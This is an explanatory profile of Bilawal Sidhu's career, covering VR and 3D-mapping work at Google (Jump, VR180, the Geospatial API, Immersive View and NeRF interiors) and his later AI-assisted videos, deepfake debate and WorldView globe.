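# Bilawal Sidhu's career, from Google's 3D maps to The TED AI Show

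## Early visual effects work and virtual reality at Google

Bilawal Sidhu is a technologist and video creator who worked at Google from 2017 to 2023 and later hosted *The TED AI Show*, an interview podcast on artificial intelligence (AI) that the conference organisation TED launched on 21 May 2024. His standing with that audience came from six years of work on Google products that make computers interpret pictures of the real world, and from using AI tools in his own videos. In its speaker biography, TED stresses how openly he shares his working methods. He began at Google in virtual reality (VR), producing concerts, award shows and advertisements as images that surround viewers and replace their view of the real world, usually in a headset.

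Most of the public record of these early years comes from Sidhu himself, through interviews, a career profile and event organisers' biographies of him. Google's posts and the trade press of the time confirm the products and many of the events, but they rarely name the people who worked on them.

### From backyard films to Deloitte

Sidhu learned about the software behind film effects at 11 from the television programme *Mega Movie Magic*. In an August 2024 interview with the investor Jim O'Shaughnessy, he recalled learning 3D Studio Max, a program for building and animating 3D objects, from huge manuals with sample projects on CD-ROM, because YouTube did not exist yet. He wanted to make visual effects (VFX), which combine filmed footage with computer-made or computer-altered imagery. His examples were a backyard lightsaber battle with friends and a climb down a slide that stood in for a spaceship's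 exit.

Sidhu still thinks in terms of visual effects. Augmented reality (AR) draws digital objects over a live view of the real world, on a phone or through glasses, and he described it to O'Shaughnessy as "just the visual effects pipeline in real time". To put a spaceship in a backyard, a visual effects artist has to work out how the camera moved, where the ground lies and where the light comes from, and then draw the ship to match. An AR app has to solve the same problems in a fraction of a second.

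He earned a degree in computer science and business administration at the University of Southern California. According to the show notes of Building the Open Metaverse, a podcast that interviewed him in October 2023, he kept up his creative work while studying. He then joined the consulting firm Deloitte. According to TED's biography, he built AR and VR products for companies at Deloitte Digital, the firm's technology and design arm. An unsigned profile, YesPress' *Bilawal Sidhu*, is more specific but less reliable. It describes tools for field-service workers on two early pairs of smart glasses, Google Glass and Epson's Moverio.

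Sources give conflicting dates for Sidhu's time at Deloitte. Stackforce's *Bilawal Sidhu*, a copy of his career profile on a site that lists professionals, has him at Deloitte Consulting as an analyst from 2011 to 2012 and at Deloitte Digital from 2014 to 2016. YesPress gives a single stretch at Deloitte Digital from 2013 to 2017. The profile's end date has better support, because Adam Alonzi's *Virtual Reality* (2016), a podcast episode from 30 September that year, introduces him as a "VR supervisor" who ran a small studio, Imaginfinity, in San Francisco and Chandigarh, and does not mention Deloitte. The profile's start date is less certain, because YesPress puts his degree in 2013, which would mean he held the first Deloitte job before he graduated.

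Sidhu also started his YouTube channel in 2016, and he says in its description that he fell in love with making VR video that year. So when he joined Google in 2017, he had some experience producing VR video in addition to his consulting work.

### Two ways to film for a headset

According to his profile, he was a technical producer for YouTube VR and Daydream, Google's VR platform for phones, from 2017 to 2018. Google was then promoting two ways of recording VR video, and he worked with both.

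The older was Jump, which Google had announced in 2015 to make 360-degree 3D video easier to produce. A 360-degree video surrounds the viewer with moving pictures and lets them look in any direction. Most such videos lacked depth. ETCentric's *Google Launches Jump Camera Rig and 3D Video Assembler* quoted *Variety*'s remark that watching one in a headset "feels like sitting in a round room without corners". Depth requires a separate picture for each eye. This is harder to provide for a full circle than for a viewer looking straight ahead, because the eyes move to new positions as the head turns, and no rig can hold a lens at every one of them.

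In *Jump*, a post for Google's blog, Sameer Agarwal (2016) explained how his team dealt with this. The first rig, the GoPro Odyssey, held 16 off-the-shelf cameras in a ring, about 22.5 degrees apart. The finished video contains a mosaic for each eye, and each part of the mosaic approximates what that eye would see if the head faced that way. The cameras capture some parts directly, and the Jump Assembler software generates the rest, a step called view interpolation.

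To create views between two neighbouring cameras, the software compares their images and finds where each pixel in one appears in the other. This produces an "optical flow", a map of how far everything shifts between the two viewpoints. The software then moves the pixels part of the way. If a lamp post shifts 40 pixels between the two images, it should shift 10 pixels for a viewpoint a quarter of the way from one camera to the other. Agarwal's team also made the flow consistent over time, since matches that changed from frame to frame would make the picture flicker. An editor can handle the output like any other video file. However, headsets distort these panoramas, and the team had to work out how near an object could come before viewers struggled to fuse the left-eye and right-eye images into one.

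All of this predates Sidhu's arrival, and the other format, VR180, very nearly does too. Google launched it in June 2017. In *The world as you see it with VR180*, Frank Rodriguez (2017), a product manager at YouTube, presented it as VR video that people could shoot as they would with any other camera. The format keeps the 3D effect but leaves out everything behind the viewer. Rodriguez had data to support this choice, which showed that viewers of 360-degree videos spent 75% of their time looking at the front 90 degrees.

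VFX Voice's *VR180* (2018) describes several practical effects of halving the sphere. The same number of pixels covers half the area, so the picture can be sharper or the file smaller. The crew can stand behind the camera without appearing in the shot, and filmmakers can skip the stitching that a ring of cameras requires. Some of the developers and analysts in the article were unimpressed, including Tom Szirtes of the London studio Mbryonic, who called VR180 "really just a widescreen stereoscopic format". The article also said the format was not virtual reality, since the viewer cannot interact with anything. Vangelis Lympouridis, founder of the studio Enosis VR, thought the loss of immersion was minor for concerts and sport, the category that included Sidhu's live work.

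### Live events and advertisements

According to his profile, the live streaming began as a side project with one pilot, a VR180 broadcast by the YouTube performers the Merrell Twins. It grew to cover the Coachella music festival, the Teen Choice Awards, the basketball player Kevin Durant and Elton John. VFX Voice had listed VR180 titles for all of these except Elton John by January 2018, so most of the programme is well documented, but Sidhu's part in it and the audience figures come only from him. He credits the live streams with more than 5 million views and more than 3.5 years of watch time. Those figures imply an average of about 22 seconds a view, so many viewers evidently left quickly.

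The format had advanced considerably by Coachella in April 2018. In *Behind the scenes*, Matt Apfel (2018), Google's director of immersive content, described a stream of more than 25 performances over 20 hours, with about as many cameras. Google's crew also added AR to the live picture. Several cameras sent their positions to servers, where a custom 3D graphics engine used them to place digital objects in the scene, such as confetti that fell over the crowd when the beat dropped. The backyard lightsaber effects had posed the same problem, but Google's crew solved it during a live broadcast. Apfel does not name Sidhu, and the profile does not specify which parts of the Coachella production Sidhu handled.

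Sidhu's profile claims more than 70 million views and 2.1 million hours of watch time for his VR productions as a whole, or a little under two minutes a view. It also lists partnerships with Nestlé, Pepsi, Gatorade and Mahindra Racing, an Indian team in the electric racing series Formula E. According to the profile, one of these partnerships produced the fifth most viewed VR video on YouTube, with a view-through rate of 61%. The view-through rate is the share of people shown an advertisement who keep watching instead of skipping it.

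There is outside evidence for the film, at least. Think with Google, the company's marketing publication, reported the same 61% for a 360-degree Mahindra advertisement about the race in Marrakesh, along with more than 30 million views, so this is almost certainly the video Sidhu means. Carlos Chegado, who was on the shoot, writes in *Mahindra Racing* that the crew had to mix three cameras with little in common, because each could do a job the others couldn't: a Z CAM S1 on the racing car, a small Samsung 360-degree camera, and the YI HALO, Google's second Jump rig. Tittar Lodge Productions, the company of the Indian actor Gul Panag, edited the result. Chegado also reports 30 million views.

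If Sidhu's total of 70 million includes this film, this one advertisement accounts for more than two-fifths of it. Advertisers generally pay to have such films shown, so the count is a poor guide to how many people sought out VR. The Pepsi, Nestlé and Gatorade projects have no comparable public figures.

### From making films to managing the tools

According to his profile, Sidhu became a product manager in Google's AR and VR group in 2018. The change may have come late in the year, since he still signed himself "Producer, Google AR/VR" that October. His main product was a better way of stitching Jump footage.

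Google's *Announcing high-quality stitching for Jump* explains that optical flow compares only two images at a time and makes mistakes when a scene has repeated patterns, such as railings, or when one object hides another. The new method, multi-view stereo, estimates each pixel's distance using every camera that can see that spot. If a pole blocks one camera's view, the software can use neighbouring cameras. The method produced cleaner seams and sharper depth maps, which record the distance to every pixel in the picture. Road to VR names the Google engineer David Gallup as the author of the explanation. Sidhu says he turned the technique into a product and shipped it.

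In his post *Seeing art in a new way*, Sidhu (2018) showed filmmakers what they could do with a depth map, using two VR films by the YouTube studio SoKrispyMedia as examples. Effects artists usually film actors against a green screen so that they can replace the background. For a 360-degree shot, the screen may have to wrap around the whole scene. After filming *Video Game Vehicle*, the studio found that its screen had been too small. Artists can also use a depth map to cut out the actors, by keeping everything nearer than a chosen distance and removing the rest. According to Sidhu, this took a few clicks and saved the studio days of reshooting.

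The post also covers lighting. A computer-made car looks false in real footage unless it reflects its surroundings, so crews normally measure the light on set separately. A Jump panorama already records the light from every direction, so the artists could use it to light the car. In *Do Not Touch*, a film about people who jump into the paintings in a museum, the studio also used style transfer, an AI technique that redraws footage in the style of a given picture, to give each character the look of the painting they had entered. Sidhu was already explaining AI to video makers as another effects tool six years before the podcast.

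The post was written by a Google employee to promote a Google service, and the time saved is his estimate. But it starts with a problem a film crew had run into, then identifies the computer vision technique that fixed it. It would have been hard to write without knowing both the research and filming.

Sidhu's profile says he played the same role for less finished technology. He reports drawing up the research plans for Google's 3D perception team and for ARCore, the company's software kit for AR on phones, and launching an ARCore feature for recording a scene and adding AR to it afterwards. He also lists research on light fields and volumetric capture. Both addressed a weakness of Jump and VR180, which let viewers turn their heads but not lean to see around an object. A light field records the light that reaches many nearby points, so that software can draw the view from positions in between.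 In 2018, Google researchers demonstrated a light field system that blended thousands of images in real time, and the Jump team helped work out where the camera had been for each image. Volumetric capture surrounds a performer with cameras and produces a moving 3D figure that a viewer can walk around. Sidhu names the projects DeepView, Holodeck and The Relightables. His profile is the only source that connects him with them, and it describes his role as planning, "helping turn research into product".

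Virtual Reality Times' *Google to Shut Down its Jump VR Platform in June* reported that Jump would accept no new footage after 26 June 2019. Google said newer cameras, formats and editing tools had reduced demand. That year, Sidhu joined the group that builds Google's 3D map as product lead for photogrammetry, which means making a 3D model of a place from many overlapping photographs. The work used geometry familiar from Jump, where multi-view stereo had found the distance to an object such as a lamp post by locating it in images from several cameras on one rig. His new colleagues did much the same for whole cities, using pictures taken from the air and from the street.

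## Google's 3D map, the ARCore Geospatial API and Immersive View

When Sidhu became product lead for photogrammetry in 2019, Google had already spent about ten years refining the technique, as Thomas Escobar, another senior product manager on Google Maps, explained in *Google Maps 101* (2019). According to Stackforce, Sidhu's customers included Google Maps, Google Earth, the AR and VR teams and businesses outside the company. In 2021 he moved to the consumer side of Google Maps, and in May 2022 Google announced two products he had worked on there, both of which rely on the same stock of photographs. The ARCore Geospatial API lets an app work out exactly where a phone is and attach AR content to real places, and Immersive View lets people look around a place in 3D before they go.

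### How photographs become a 3D map

Google collects pictures from three heights. Satellites cover the whole globe, but their images are less sharp than those from aerial surveys, according to Google's *Ask a Techspert*. PhoneArena's *Google explains how Earth's incredible 3D imagery and Pixel's live wallpapers were made* describes survey planes with five cameras, one pointing straight down and four angled forwards, backwards and to the sides to capture walls as well as roofs. Street View cars take pictures from the ground. In 2019 each car carried nine cameras and a lidar scanner, which measures distance with laser beams, and Google had covered more than 10 million miles.

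The software first lines up these pictures by finding details that appear in several of them, such as the corner of a window. It uses where those details appear in each picture to work out each camera's position and direction, which engineers together call its "pose". It can then calculate distances as Jump's stitching did. It merges the resulting depth maps into a mesh, a continuous surface of small triangles, and lays the photographs over it. Sidhu lists "global pose & geometry" among his responsibilities, which covers most of this process.

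Photos of the same building taken from a plane and from a car are hard to align because the angles are very different and the photos are often taken in different years. Escobar reported that Google could match street, aerial and satellite images to within about a metre.

Trees remained a weak point. Sidhu discussed them on his podcast in January 2025 with Brian McClendon, who co-founded the company whose software became Google Earth and who later led Google's Maps and Street View teams. McClendon explained that trees move between photographs, drop their leaves and contain a huge amount of detail (TED, 2025). Sidhu called the results "broccoli trees".

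### Finding a phone from what its camera sees

Google also uses its street photographs to locate phones. Sidhu described this to McClendon as a "machine readable map", which software reads and users never see. Google needed it because GPS works badly in cities. A GPS receiver calculates its position from the time radio signals take to reach it from several satellites. Tilman Reinhardt, an engineer on Google Maps, explained in *Using Global Localization to Improve Navigation* (2019) that tall buildings block some of those signals and reflect others. The error can put someone on the wrong side of the street or even a few blocks away. GPS also doesn't provide the phone's heading, the direction it faces. The phone's compass does, but cars, pipes and electrical wiring can throw it off by up to 180 degrees.

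Google's alternative is its visual positioning system (VPS), which locates a device by matching its camera image against a stored 3D map. According to Google's developer documentation, neural networks pick out details from tens of billions of Street View images that should stay recognisable for a long time, such as the outline of a building. Reinhardt's team trained the software to ignore trees and construction sites, whose details are less likely to last. Google then combines the chosen details into a cloud of trillions of 3D points.

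The rest happens when someone holds up a phone:

1. The phone sends a request to Google, with GPS and its other sensors giving a rough idea of where it is.
2. A neural network picks out recognisable details in the camera image.
3. Google's software matches those details to points in the cloud.
4. The software calculates the phone's position and heading and returns them to the app.

The last step is to calculate the camera's position and heading. Suppose the software has matched the corner of a roof, the top of a doorway and the edge of a bridge. The place where each detail appears in the image gives its direction from the lens, and the map gives its real position. With enough matches, only one camera position and heading would put every detail where the image shows it.

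Sidhu put the error of ordinary GPS at about five metres in position and 30 degrees in heading. If an app is meant to show a sign over a café door 20 metres away, a 30-degree heading error moves the sign about 10 metres to one side (20 × sin 30°), which on a shopping street could put it over another business. The position error can shift it by up to another five metres. A one-degree heading error would move the sign only about 35 centimetres (20 × sin 1°), so it would still be over the door.

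The displacement caused by a heading error also grows with distance. At 100 metres, a 30-degree error moves the sign about 50 metres and a one-degree error about 1.7 metres, while a five-metre position error still moves it five metres. Beyond about 10 metres, a 30-degree heading error therefore moves the sign more than the position error does, and GPS cannot correct it.

Sidhu did not start this work. Reinhardt published his account in February 2019, when Google was already preparing to test AR walking directions with a small group of volunteers. He still counted darkness, snowstorms and heavy rain as unsolved problems. Google released the walking directions later that year as Live View, which draws arrows over the camera's view of the street.

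### The ARCore Geospatial API

Google gave outside developers access to VPS on 11 May 2022. Sidhu and Lai (2022) announced it in *Make the world your canvas with the ARCore Geospatial API*. Sidhu signed for Google Maps, and Eric Lai, a group product manager, signed for ARCore. Cloud Anchors, which Google had offered developers since 2019, lets several people see the same AR object in the same spot, but someone has to scan the place first. With the Geospatial API, a developer can enter a latitude, longitude and altitude without visiting the place. The API was free, worked on compatible Android and Apple devices, and covered more than 87 countries. Sidhu and Lai promised a position and heading in less than a second, but gave no accuracy figure in metres or degrees.

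Altitude is harder to specify than latitude or longitude because the standard system, WGS84, measures height from a smooth mathematical model of the Earth, which can lie well above or below the actual pavement. A developer who gets the altitude wrong may bury a virtual statue or leave it floating. As alternatives, Google's documentation now lists terrain anchors, which measure height from the ground, and rooftop anchors, which measure it from the top of a building.

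Coverage also varies from street to street. According to Google's guidance, GPS may be accurate enough in open country, but the API needs VPS indoors and among tall buildings. Developers can check in advance whether VPS is available and hide the button that starts AR where it isn't.

Several early partners needed more precise locations than GPS could provide. The scooter and bike companies Bird, Lime and WeMo wanted to confirm that riders had parked in a valid spot, and a five-metre error can make a scooter in a parking bay appear to be in the middle of the pavement. Lime was running pilots in London, Paris, Tel Aviv, Bordeaux, Madrid and San Diego. In Melbourne, Telstra and Accenture used the API to guide visitors at Marvel Stadium to their seats, food stands and toilets. The Japanese companies DOCOMO and Curiosity were building a game in which players fight virtual dragons in front of Tokyo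 landmarks. Google also released the code of two sample apps, one for popping virtual balloons and one for planting virtual gardens. Sidhu and Lai reported no results from any of these projects in their post.

By the time of the podcast, McClendon worked for Niantic, which makes the AR game *Pokémon Go* and asks players to scan statues, parks and other places where people gather. He told Sidhu that Google Maps lacked the detail to show exactly where someone stood relative to a statue or a pavement. Sidhu agreed that Google and its competitors mostly covered places a car could reach. McClendon was promoting a rival positioning system, but his criticism is reasonable. Google builds its point cloud from Street View, so it has no points to match on a park path that no Street View camera has visited.

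Google is extending the API from phones to headsets and glasses. At its 2026 developer conference, it announced a preview for Android XR, its operating system for those devices. Google's documentation for that version, updated in October 2026, gives the accuracy figures missing from the launch post. When VPS can locate the user, the position is often within a metre and the heading within a degree. Errors of that size would keep the café sign within about 1.35 metres of its proper place.

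Google's *Building a Mixed-Reality Tour Guide with Android XR* describes a demonstration in which the company's Gemini AI model plans a walking tour and 3D markers lead the wearer along it. If the software can't find the wearer's position, it prompts them to walk to an outdoor public space and look around.

### Immersive View

Google announced Immersive View at the same event as the Geospatial API. Google's *Immersive view coming soon to Maps* says the company combined billions of Street View and aerial images into a model that people could explore. Someone planning a trip to London could fly over Westminster, move a slider to see it at another time of day or in different weather, then drop to street level to check the traffic and look inside a restaurant. Google said the feature would start rolling out in Los Angeles, London, New York, San Francisco and Tokyo later in 2022. Rubloff's *Google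 announces new Google Maps experience featuring Neural Radiance Fields (NeRFs)* reports, based on a LinkedIn post by Sidhu, that all five cities had it by 8 February 2023. Sidhu listed Amsterdam, Dublin, Florence, Madrid, Barcelona and Venice as the next cities.

Google promised that Immersive View would work on "just about any phone and device", even though a detailed city model is hard for a phone to render. According to Sidhu's profile, the method is pixel streaming, in which a server draws the scene and sends it to the phone as video. When the user swipes, the phone sends the movement to the server, which draws the next view. The phone only has to play video, but Google has to provide computing power for everyone exploring at the same time, and a slow connection makes the picture lag behind the user's finger.

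For the insides of restaurants and cafés, Google used a neural radiance field (NeRF), a neural network trained on photographs of a scene to draw it from new viewpoints. A mesh with photographs pasted over it reproduces glass, reflections and soft light poorly, because their appearance changes as the viewer moves. A NeRF takes a point in space and a viewing direction and produces a colour and a density, which measures how much that point blocks the light, so it needs no fixed surface. To draw one pixel, the software follows a line out from the camera, runs the network on many points along it and blends the results. During training, it compares the pixels it draws with those in the photographs and adjusts the network until they match.

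*Reconstructing indoor spaces with NeRF* (Seefelder and Duckworth, 2023) describes how Google did this for real venues. A professional photographer spent up to an hour photographing each one with a DSLR camera. Software then blurred any personal information, worked out the camera's position and angle for each photograph, and trained a separate network for each venue.

Dim bars and changing light caused problems. A basic NeRF may account for a change in brightness by placing cloudy patches in mid-air, so the team gave the network two extra inputs for each photograph. One was the camera's exposure, and the other was a set of learned numbers that let the network account for differences in lighting. The team also built on mip-NeRF 360, which was slower than Nvidia's popular Instant NGP but produced fewer visual errors.

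For these interiors, Google rendered a 360-degree video along a set path through each venue and delivered it with the systems that YouTube uses. Running a NeRF live for each user would have taken so much computing power that it would have limited how many people could use the feature. Viewers can move forwards or backwards along the path, but they cannot leave it. Unlike the rigs Sidhu had worked with at YouTube VR, the camera in a NeRF is virtual, so it can pass over furniture or through a window, and the team can smooth its route after the shoot.

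In Immersive View, the streets and skylines came from the combined Street View and aerial images, and neural radiance fields (NeRF) supplied the interiors. Rubloff overstated NeRF's role when he wrote of "cities featuring Neural Radiance Fields". Four months later, Seefelder and Duckworth still listed outdoor scenes as an open research question. Google has since added Immersive View to Google Maps for Android XR, according to Unity, which makes software for building 3D apps.

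### Who deserves the credit

Event biographies tend to present Sidhu as the manager behind both products. His own formal biography describes him as "leading" a group of 3D mapping projects that includes them. He said on a podcast that he had spent years "developing" this technology at Google, although he also said that it rested on foundations McClendon had laid. The job list in his profile is more precise, describing him in the photogrammetry role as the counterpart to more than 60 full-time software engineers, most of them with doctorates.

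A product manager decides what a team should build, for whom, and what the first version can do without. Sidhu's description of his work on an earlier ARCore feature fits this role. He says he set the strategy, defined the smallest useful version, signed up partners and launched it. Engineers work out how to build the product, and they usually report to an engineering manager rather than the product manager. For the Geospatial API, product managers had to consider whether to charge for it, which countries to include and which companies should try it first. Engineers had to design networks that ignored trees and returned a position within a second. The product decisions mattered because Google had used VPS in its own app for about three years before other companies could build on it. But the launch post does not show which of those decisions Sidhu made and which Lai made.

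Other product managers worked on the same technology. Escobar was explaining Google's photogrammetry and VPS to the public in 2019. Lai (2023) wrote the follow-up, *Build transformative augmented reality experiences with new ARCore and geospatial features*, alone, a year after the API launch, when Sidhu had left Google. For the indoor views, Seefelder and Duckworth name 18 contributors and thank nine other people for their advice, but Sidhu is not among them. His absence makes it hard to credit him with the NeRF work itself, but it does not rule out a part in planning the feature, because they were writing after he left and mainly crediting research and engineering.

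His profile also lists two patents. Justia's *Patents by Inventor Jan Stria* shows that Google filed for the first in April 2021 and received it in March 2024. The eight inventors listed are Ignacio Garcia Dorado, Charles Goran, Jordi Serrano Berbel, Luke Barrington, Sidhu, Thomas Windheuser, Escobar and Jan Stria. Goran and Barrington are also among the people thanked for their advice on the indoor views.

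Google's *Location-specific three-dimensional models responsive to location-related queries* (2024) describes a system that answers a search for a place with a 3D model of it. If someone looks up a monument, for example, the software finds it in a large model of the area, cuts it out from its surroundings and sends the user either the model or pictures drawn from it. It can also add simulated weather or traffic. A follow-up patent application from the same eight people claims a method for making a video of a place from several viewpoints and storing it for a later search.

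The system in the patent partly resembles Immersive View, which Google announced 13 months after the first filing. Both can simulate weather and send a phone rendered images instead of a 3D model. But the patent focuses on isolating a single place, while Immersive View shows a whole neighbourhood. The patent is good evidence that Sidhu helped develop ideas close to the product with seven colleagues, but much weaker evidence that he invented Immersive View.

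The second "patent", *Creation and usage of multidimensional reality capture* (European Patent Office, 2023), is still only an application, which Google filed in September 2020. It describes a system that scans a physical space with a phone or similar device and stores the raw sensor readings together with the shapes calculated from them and labels identifying those shapes. People could then search the scan by object, lighting or distance, or remove something from it.

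Prosecution Insights' *Creation and usage of multidimensional reality capture* records that a US examiner rejected the claims as obvious in April 2026. The examiner argued that a skilled engineer could have reached the main claim by combining four earlier patent documents, including one on searchable 3D scans and another on guiding users as they move a camera. The rejection was "final" in US patent terms, but Google could still respond, and the application remained open at the end of May 2026. Patent Leaderboard's *Bilawal Singh Sidhu* lists one issued patent for him, the one he shares with seven colleagues.

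## Independent work as a creator, toolmaker and investor

While at Google, Sidhu also made short effects videos on his own under the name BillyFX. He told O'Shaughnessy that one of them, about the "Raid Area 51" joke, helped his TikTok account take off. In the summer of 2019, a Facebook event invited people to storm a secret air force site in Nevada, and Sidhu made his video while the joke was still spreading. He had about 120,000 TikTok followers in 2020, though that count is poorly documented, and nearly a million in 2024. YesPress gives an undated figure of about a million. In August 2024, O'Shaughnessy credited him with 360 million views in all.

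Sidhu looks for a subject that already has people's attention, pictures what it would look like if it were true, and gives himself between four hours and a weekend to make the video. He borrows freely from other people's work. For one video, he took a widely shared clip of an airline passenger who insisted that someone on board wasn't real, turned her into an alien, and cut to a scene from a Scooby-Doo film. He told O’Shaughnessy that he got the camera move joining the two from someone else's video.

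Sidhu left Google in the spring of 2023. O'Shaughnessy gives the clearest explanation, saying that Sidhu went "all-in on his creative projects" after his short videos had drawn millions of views. In the interview, Sidhu himself talked about what one person could now make. He said that effects a Hollywood director could only have wished for in 2009 were available for a cheap monthly subscription and often didn't even need a powerful computer.

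His example for beginners was Skyglass, a phone app that places a person in a computer-generated set. The app uses the phone's AR sensors to track the camera's movement, cuts the person out of the background and relights them to match the scene. It streams the set from a server, as Immersive View does with its city models. Users can also export the person and the background separately and finish the shot in an editing program.

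### The newsletter and the technical videos

Sidhu directs people who want entertainment to BillyFX on TikTok and YouTube, and people who want to learn about new tools to his X and LinkedIn accounts and his newsletter, *Creative Tech Digest*. One of his explanatory videos challenged the marketing of the *Top Gun* sequel, which had emphasized real flying. Sidhu pointed out that the film had 2,400 visual effects shots and that many of its jets were computer models based on a detailed scan of a real one.

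Sidhu has since added long interviews on the *Bilawal Sidhu Podcast*, where he promises listeners "technical depth and zero fluff". An episode with Cameron Adams, a co-founder of the design company Canva, is gentler than that promise suggests. Sidhu asks useful questions about why Canva bet on the web browser and which AI models it builds itself, but he introduces the company as an "empire" that should worry Adobe and spends much of the conversation agreeing with Adams.

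The technical videos on 3D capture are closest to his old job, and the field's methods changed within months of his departure. NeRFs, which Google used for restaurant interiors, take a lot of computing power to draw. In August 2023, researchers in France and Germany published Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured 3D points that a computer can draw in real time.

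Like photogrammetry, Gaussian splatting starts by working out camera positions from overlapping photographs or video frames. This step also produces a sparse set of points on the visible surfaces. The software then turns each point into a "splat", a blurry ellipsoid that fades towards the edge. Each splat has a position, size, stretch, orientation and opacity, and a colour that can change with the viewing angle to reproduce reflections.

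As in NeRF training, the software adjusts all those values until its pictures match the photographs. Where detail is missing, it copies splats or splits them into smaller ones, and it deletes any that have become almost transparent. A finished scene can contain millions of splats.

To colour a pixel, the computer blends the splats in front of it from nearest to farthest. If the nearest has an opacity of 0.5 at that pixel, it supplies half the colour. A second splat of 0.5 takes half of what remains, or 25%, and a solid one behind it supplies the last 25%. In general, a splat's share is its own opacity multiplied by the fraction of light that every nearer splat lets through:

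share of splat *i* = αᵢ × (1 − α₁) × (1 − α₂) × … × (1 − αᵢ₋₁)

NeRF blends colours by the same rule, but it must run a neural network to get each colour and density. A high-definition frame has about two million pixels, so at 100 samples a pixel, a basic NeRF runs its network about 200 million times per frame. A computer only has to sort and paint splats, which graphics chips do very quickly, and it does no work on empty space.

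Phones could already film a scene for a NeRF. With splatting, an ordinary phone or web browser could also display the result. Training took minutes, so someone could walk around a market stall filming it and soon afterwards move through a 3D copy on the same screen. Some apps did the training on a server, and later ones did it on the phone. The copies have weaknesses that matter to an effects artist. They have no solid surface for a digital character to stand on, the original lighting is baked into the colours, and anything the camera missed is blurry.

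### The Miami Mall aliens

Sidhu made his best-known fake with generative AI, which produces text, images, video or sound on request. On 1 January 2024 police responded to a large fight among teenagers at Bayside Marketplace, a shopping centre in Miami. Within days people on social media claimed that the officers had come for aliens. The fact-checker Swann, in *Aliens at a Miami mall*, called the claims "astronomically wrong", and the police publicly denied them on 5 January.

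The supposed evidence was grainy helicopter footage in which, as Sidhu put it, people zoomed in on a few dots. He decided to show what aliens 10 or 12 feet tall would look like. He described his usual process to O’Shaughnessy:

1. He makes still pictures of each shot in Midjourney, which generates images from written descriptions.
2. He gives the stills to an image-to-video tool such as Runway, Pika or Luma, which generates the frames that might follow.
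3. He combines and adjusts the clips in After Effects, Adobe's program for layering footage and effects.
4. He adds sirens and helicopter noise, a slight handheld shake, and some deliberate loss of picture quality.

The list describes how he was working in the summer of 2024. It can't be exactly how he made the Miami video, because Luma didn't release its video generator until June. But the last step explains much of why the aliens looked convincing. People expect footage of a sudden event to be shaky and compressed, and poor quality also hides the smeared edges and changing details that would reveal an AI video.

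Sidhu said the video took him a couple of hours over a weekend and would once have taken about a week. It drew 11 million views on TikTok in 24 hours, according to the show notes of O'Shaughnessy's podcast, Infinite Loops (2024). Sidhu said most viewers took it as a joke, but he was "a little worried" by others who wrote that they had known all along it was real.

He regards the technology behind deepfakes, AI-made images or recordings that pass for real ones, as dual use, because the same tools can serve artists and liars. He doubts that detection software can solve the problem, because a forger can train a generator against a published detector until some of its fakes get through. He puts more faith in labels, in viewers who look for a second source, and above all in the platforms. He argued that if nobody can solve the problem where people generate videos, companies have to solve it where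 they distribute them.

His own video is a difficult case for that answer. The label he mentioned, from the industry standard C2PA, attaches a record of how a file was made, which helps when the maker wants viewers to know. Sidhu told O’Shaughnessy that he wants his work to leave people asking whether it is real, and his account of making the Miami video doesn't mention a label. The record can also be lost if someone reposts a screen recording of the clip.

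Looking for other sources would have worked much better. Most people in a busy shopping centre carry phones, so footage of real ten-foot aliens should have appeared from hundreds of angles. However, viewers only make that check if they are already suspicious, and the believers weren't. Reverse image search can find the original of a recycled photograph, but it is little use against new pictures. Sidhu acknowledged this, and said that recycled or crudely edited fakes were still more common.

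Sidhu's argument is weakest on the platforms. He said they had "all the incentives" to stop blatant fakes from reaching huge audiences. Yet TikTok earns money from attention, and if the podcast's figure is right, it gave this video 11 million views in one day, when a warning would have mattered most. Later in the same interview, Sidhu described recommendation systems that reward volume and push creators who make 10 videos a week to make 15. He asked platforms to measure success in a way that accounted for creators' wellbeing, instead of by watch time or revenue. A platform that still maximises watch time has a reason to leave a popular fake up, particularly one that most viewers enjoy.

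### Artists' work as training data

Sidhu used to belong to what he called the "everything's a remix" camp, believing that AI companies were doing what artists had always done. That view fits the way he makes videos. By August 2024 he had partly changed his mind. He objected that companies trained on everything they could reach on the public web, raised money, and only then signed licences. Those deals paid owners who had lawyers, such as large publishers and picture agencies, but paid independent artists and YouTubers nothing.

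O'Shaughnessy, who had earlier compared training to art students copying Rembrandts in museums, replied that markets would eventually find a way to pay creators. He had recently chaired Stability AI, an image-generator company, so he had an interest in the outcome. Sidhu's objection was about bargaining power, and the museum comparison doesn't settle it. Even if training is a kind of learning, companies were paying some of the people they learned from but not others.

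Sidhu had no solution. Software can't easily identify which training pictures influenced a given result, and he expected any marketplace to pay artists a tiny fraction of a cent. A rough calculation also suggests that payments would be small. LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train image generators, lists about 5.85 billion captioned images. If a company divided $100 million equally among them, it would pay about 1.7 cents per image, and an artist with 500 pictures in the set would get about $8.50.

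Sidhu liked a suggestion from Jon Barron, a NeRF researcher at Google, that someone should train an image model only on pictures of the real world to see how much it could do without art. That would be informative, though photographers might reasonably ask about compensation too. Sidhu sympathizes with artists, but he still uses commercial generators and recommends them to others.

### WorldView

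In February 2026 Sidhu returned to maps with WorldView, a 3D globe in a web browser that displayed public data about aircraft, satellites and, in the version he showed in March, ships. He built it by "vibe coding", or describing the software in ordinary language and letting AI write the code. Accounts differ on how long it took. YesPress reports three days, and Sidhu called it a weekend project. A supportive blog post, *Ex-Google dev vibe coded a Palantir-like surveillance clone in 2 hours*, acknowledges that the broader build took a few days.

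The sources were all public. Aircraft broadcast their positions through a system called ADS-B, and ships use a similar one called AIS. Trackers publish the orbits of most satellites, and software can use these to calculate where each satellite is. WorldView also used the aircraft data to mark areas of GPS jamming. Aircraft also transmit how reliable their position readings are, so if reliability suddenly drops for many planes in one area, somebody is probably interfering with the signal. Sidhu added visual filters that imitated night vision, thermal cameras and old monitors.

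About a week after he finished the prototype, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Sidhu used a group of AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks by themselves, to save public data before websites cleared it. In *Ex-Google PM Builds God's Eye to Monitor Iran in 4D* (2026), a video made from this data, he replays the attack on the globe with a timeline, time being the fourth dimension in the title. At one point, each second of the replay covers 15 minutes.

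The replay is most useful on air traffic. It shows airliners turning back as jamming spreads, Iraq and then Kuwait closing their airspace after Iran did, and planes circling while their crews wait to learn where they can land. It would be hard to convey in writing how quickly the closures spread. The flight paths are also direct observations, since the aircraft were broadcasting their positions.

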